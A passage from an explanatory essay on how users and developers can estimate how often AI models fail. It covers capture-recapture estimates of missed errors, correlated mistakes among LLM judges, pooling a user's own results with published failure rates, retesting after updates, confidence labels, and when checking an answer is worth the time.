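An AI checker may be more useful as a supplement to human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having AI models rate every output and people rate a planned subsample, with the human ratings as the standard.

### Estimating the errors that checkers miss

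Even careful checkers miss errors. If two people check the same outputs independently, they can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds six errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second person found four of the first person's six, or two-thirds. If they catch two-thirds of all errors, their eight imply a total of

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{6 \times 8}{4} = 12$$

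Between them, the two found 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 different errors, so they probably both missed about two.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers use it to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compares several versions in simulated inspections and recommends one that corrects for small counts by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end. Here it gives (7 × 9) / 5 − 1, or 11.6 errors.

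Both versions assume that an error one person finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 errors, ten obvious and ten subtle, and each person has a 90% chance of finding an obvious error and a 10% chance of finding a subtle one. On average, each person finds ten errors and about eight are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 12. Together they have found almost that many, so they would conclude that hardly any errors are left, when about eight remain.

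The same problem appears in real inspections. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used NASA professionals' inspections of software requirements documents with known faults. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The 12 errors in the example are therefore better treated as a minimum.

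A low estimate of the total number of faults may still be good enough for deciding whether to check again. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a team that wants to find at least 57% of faults and has found 20 of 30. If it wrongly estimates the total at 24, it will think it has found 83% instead of 67%, but it has met its target either way.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If two of the eight errors the second person reported were not real, the total should be 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 instead of 12. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, found this effect in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A simple text search for links between parts of the proof was wrong about 18% of the links it reported, which made the estimate 22% too high. Two people should therefore agree on which findings are real errors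 before they count the overlap.

AI models are poor checks on one another because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one, so using a checker from another provider may not help much.

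A common shortcut is to run several models and have a person review only the cases where the models disagree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines this approach for four AI systems that searched company filings for loan conditions. The reviewer would not see about 89% of the filings, including any on which all four systems made the same mistake. No calculation based on the systems' answers alone can reveal such mistakes. Two people who check in different ways, for example by reading the sources and by redoing the calculations, would probably miss fewer of the same mistakes.

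### Starting from a published rate

A new user has few results of their own, and a published average may describe people with quite different needs. Partial pooling combines the two. The user starts from the published failure rate for the most similar group of users and kind of task, then updates it with their own results using the beta-binomial rule. If *p*₀ is the published rate and the user trusts it as much as *n*₀ earlier requests, then after *x* failures in *n* requests the estimate is

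$$w\,\frac{x}{n} + (1-w)\,p_0, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+n_0}$$

The weight *w* on the user's own record grows with the number of requests. In this example, the published rate is 8%, *n*₀ is 100, and 4% of the user's own requests fail.

| Own requests checked | Own failures | Weight on own record | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 8.0% |
| 25 | 1 | 20% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 50% | 6.0% |
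| 400 | 16 | 80% | 4.8% |
| 1,600 | 64 | 94% | 4.2% |

The user should count failures by checking outputs, because a record of noticed failures would pull the estimate too low.

The right value of *n*₀ depends on how much users in the group differ from one another. If their personal failure rates have a standard deviation of σ, it is

$$n_0 = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

The table's *n*₀ of 100 assumes that users' rates have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. If users differ more, with a standard deviation of five points, *n*₀ falls to about 28, and a user's own record outweighs the published rate after 29 requests. Users have to guess *n*₀ unless the provider publishes the standard deviation as well as the average.

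Pooling can also make an estimate worse. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), it helps most when a person's own data are noisy and the starting rate, such as a published figure, is close to the truth. For a user with a true failure rate of 5%, the published figure alone is more accurate than an estimate from 25 of their own requests if it is within about 4.4 percentage points of the truth. To be more accurate than an estimate from 400 requests, it would have to be within 1.1 points. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a simulation study of school test results, found that estimates for very small groups became less accurate when they used data from a dissimilar group.

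Even a well-chosen starting rate leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person with a short record, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out. After 25 requests, the estimate for the user in the table is 7.2%, but the plausible range is roughly 3% to 12%.

### Testing again after an update

In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues recommend retesting anything that a change to the model, prompt or tools might affect. A user can do this by saving perhaps 40 past tasks with known answers and rerunning them after each change.

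Repeating the same tasks keeps difficulty constant, but outcomes will still vary by chance. If two runs of the same task differ 10% of the time, about four of the 40 tasks will change outcome even without an update. These changes should include both new failures and new successes. If six tasks that used to succeed now fail and none has improved, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six chance changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Running each task several times makes the comparison more precise, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time to catch a gradual decline.

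Forty tasks are enough to reveal a serious fault but not a drop of a few percentage points. The tasks also need to match how the person works. The Claude Code bug affected only sessions that someone resumed after an idle hour, so a test that always opened a new session would have missed it.

The user should save the old answers and the marking rules along with the tasks. People's standards rise over time, and comparing old and new answers without knowing which is which helps show whether the system has got worse or the user has become stricter. The user should also keep the tasks offline, because a developer could otherwise unknowingly train a later model on them.

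### Retrying tasks that once failed

A fixed test set doesn't help with tasks the user has given up on, unless it includes some of them. The user can schedule retries for these abandoned tasks. One simple rule is to try three tasks of that kind every few months and start delegating them again if at least two succeed. This rule gives the user a 90% chance of resuming if the system now succeeds 80% of the time, and a 10% chance of resuming by mistake if it still succeeds only 20% of the time.

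How often to retry a task depends on how fast AI systems improve. On the curve used earlier for METR's time horizons, if systems complete a task 23% of the time, their success rate would rise to 50% after the horizon doubled twice, which takes about seven months at the recent pace. Retrying every three months would therefore catch the change fairly early, although some kinds of task may improve faster or slower than METR's tests.

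The three tasks should differ from one another and from the one that failed, because some tasks fail every time even when similar ones succeed. It also helps to use tasks the user has already done by hand, because a wrong answer then does no harm and the user can recognise it.

### What developers can measure and publish

Developers have far more data than any user, but complaints are a poor measure of failures. In the conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, users showed some reaction to only 21% of failures. *Feedback by Design* (2026), based on interviews with 16 users, describes people who repeated their request or gave up when a conversation went wrong, neither of which reaches the developer as a complaint.

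Feedback buttons don't solve the problem of estimating reliability. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Most of the others asked for negative feedback far more often, or in more detail, than positive feedback, so the responses can't give a failure rate.

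A better method is for the developer to have people review a random sample of conversations. Reviewers may not know what the user wanted, so the developer could also ask a random sample of users whether the answer worked. Reviewers can use complaints to decide which kinds of failure to look for in the sample.

Some organisations already publish parts of what users need:

| Publisher | What it measures | Main limitation |
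|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in its GPT-5.6 system card | Rule-breaking replies in a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations | The rate doesn't cover wrong answers |
| Anthropic, in its Economic Index | Claude's success on different kinds of work in real transcripts | Claude graded its own work |
| Princeton, on its reliability dashboard | Results of five runs per task for 15 models | The tasks come from two benchmarks |
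| The OmnilingualGAIA2 researchers | Success in 11 languages over three attempts | The tasks are simulated and machine-translated |

None of these sources gives a failure rate for someone who writes in Hindi and wants help with spreadsheets. That user needs results broken down jointly by language, kind of task and repeated run, along with the number of requests tested and how much the results vary among users.

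### Confidence labels and sources

Developers can also try to help users judge each answer by displaying the model's confidence or its sources. The largest recent test of this is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the team interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

In the experiment, each participant saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about houseplant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or sources with cautious or confident wording.

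Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence signal, a high signal raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as a correct answer did. The type of indicator had small effects on trust, but these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust then rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

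Confidence indicators had only a small effect before people knew an answer was wrong. This is a stronger objection to them than the effect's later disappearance, because people who know an answer is wrong no longer need a warning. However, the experiment paired high and low confidence signals with right and wrong answers alike. It therefore measured how much people believe a signal, and it can't show how much an accurate signal would help someone who has learned to rely on it.

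People also interpret confidence labels differently. In the interviews, some took 85% to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so they didn't need to check it again. The same label could therefore make some users more careful and others less careful.

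Indicators probably help most when they lead people to check. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked an AI's sources got better at deciding when to rely on it, though some still relied on it too much. Another study they cite found that highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones. In their own survey of 1,000 people, 94.7% said they sometimes checked an AI's answers, but only 1.4% said they always did.

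### When checking is worth the time

Nobody can check everything, and for many tasks nobody should. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

$$F \times d \times L > c$$

Here *F* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches an error the user would otherwise miss, *L* is the cost of a missed error and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If a factual answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, it is worth checking when a missed error would do more harm than losing 50 minutes. For a rewritten email with a 1% chance of failure, the threshold is a little over four hours. An error in most emails would do much less harm than that, but an error in a letter accepting a job offer might not. Even if only one drug dose in 10,000 were wrong, a check would be worthwhile if a mistake did more harm than losing about ten working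 weeks, as an overdose easily could.

Casual experience is good enough when failures are obvious and easy to undo, the tasks stay similar, and the product hasn't changed recently. Someone who reads every AI-rewritten email before sending it will catch most failures, and has little reason to care whether the failure rate is 1% or 3%. Casual experience can also distinguish systems with very different failure rates, such as one that fails on half of a user's requests and one that fails on a tenth.

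Personal experience is a much worse guide to whether an AI can work without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. If a user who used to correct AI-drafted emails lets an agent send them unread, the failure rate stays the same, but customers and colleagues now receive the mistakes.
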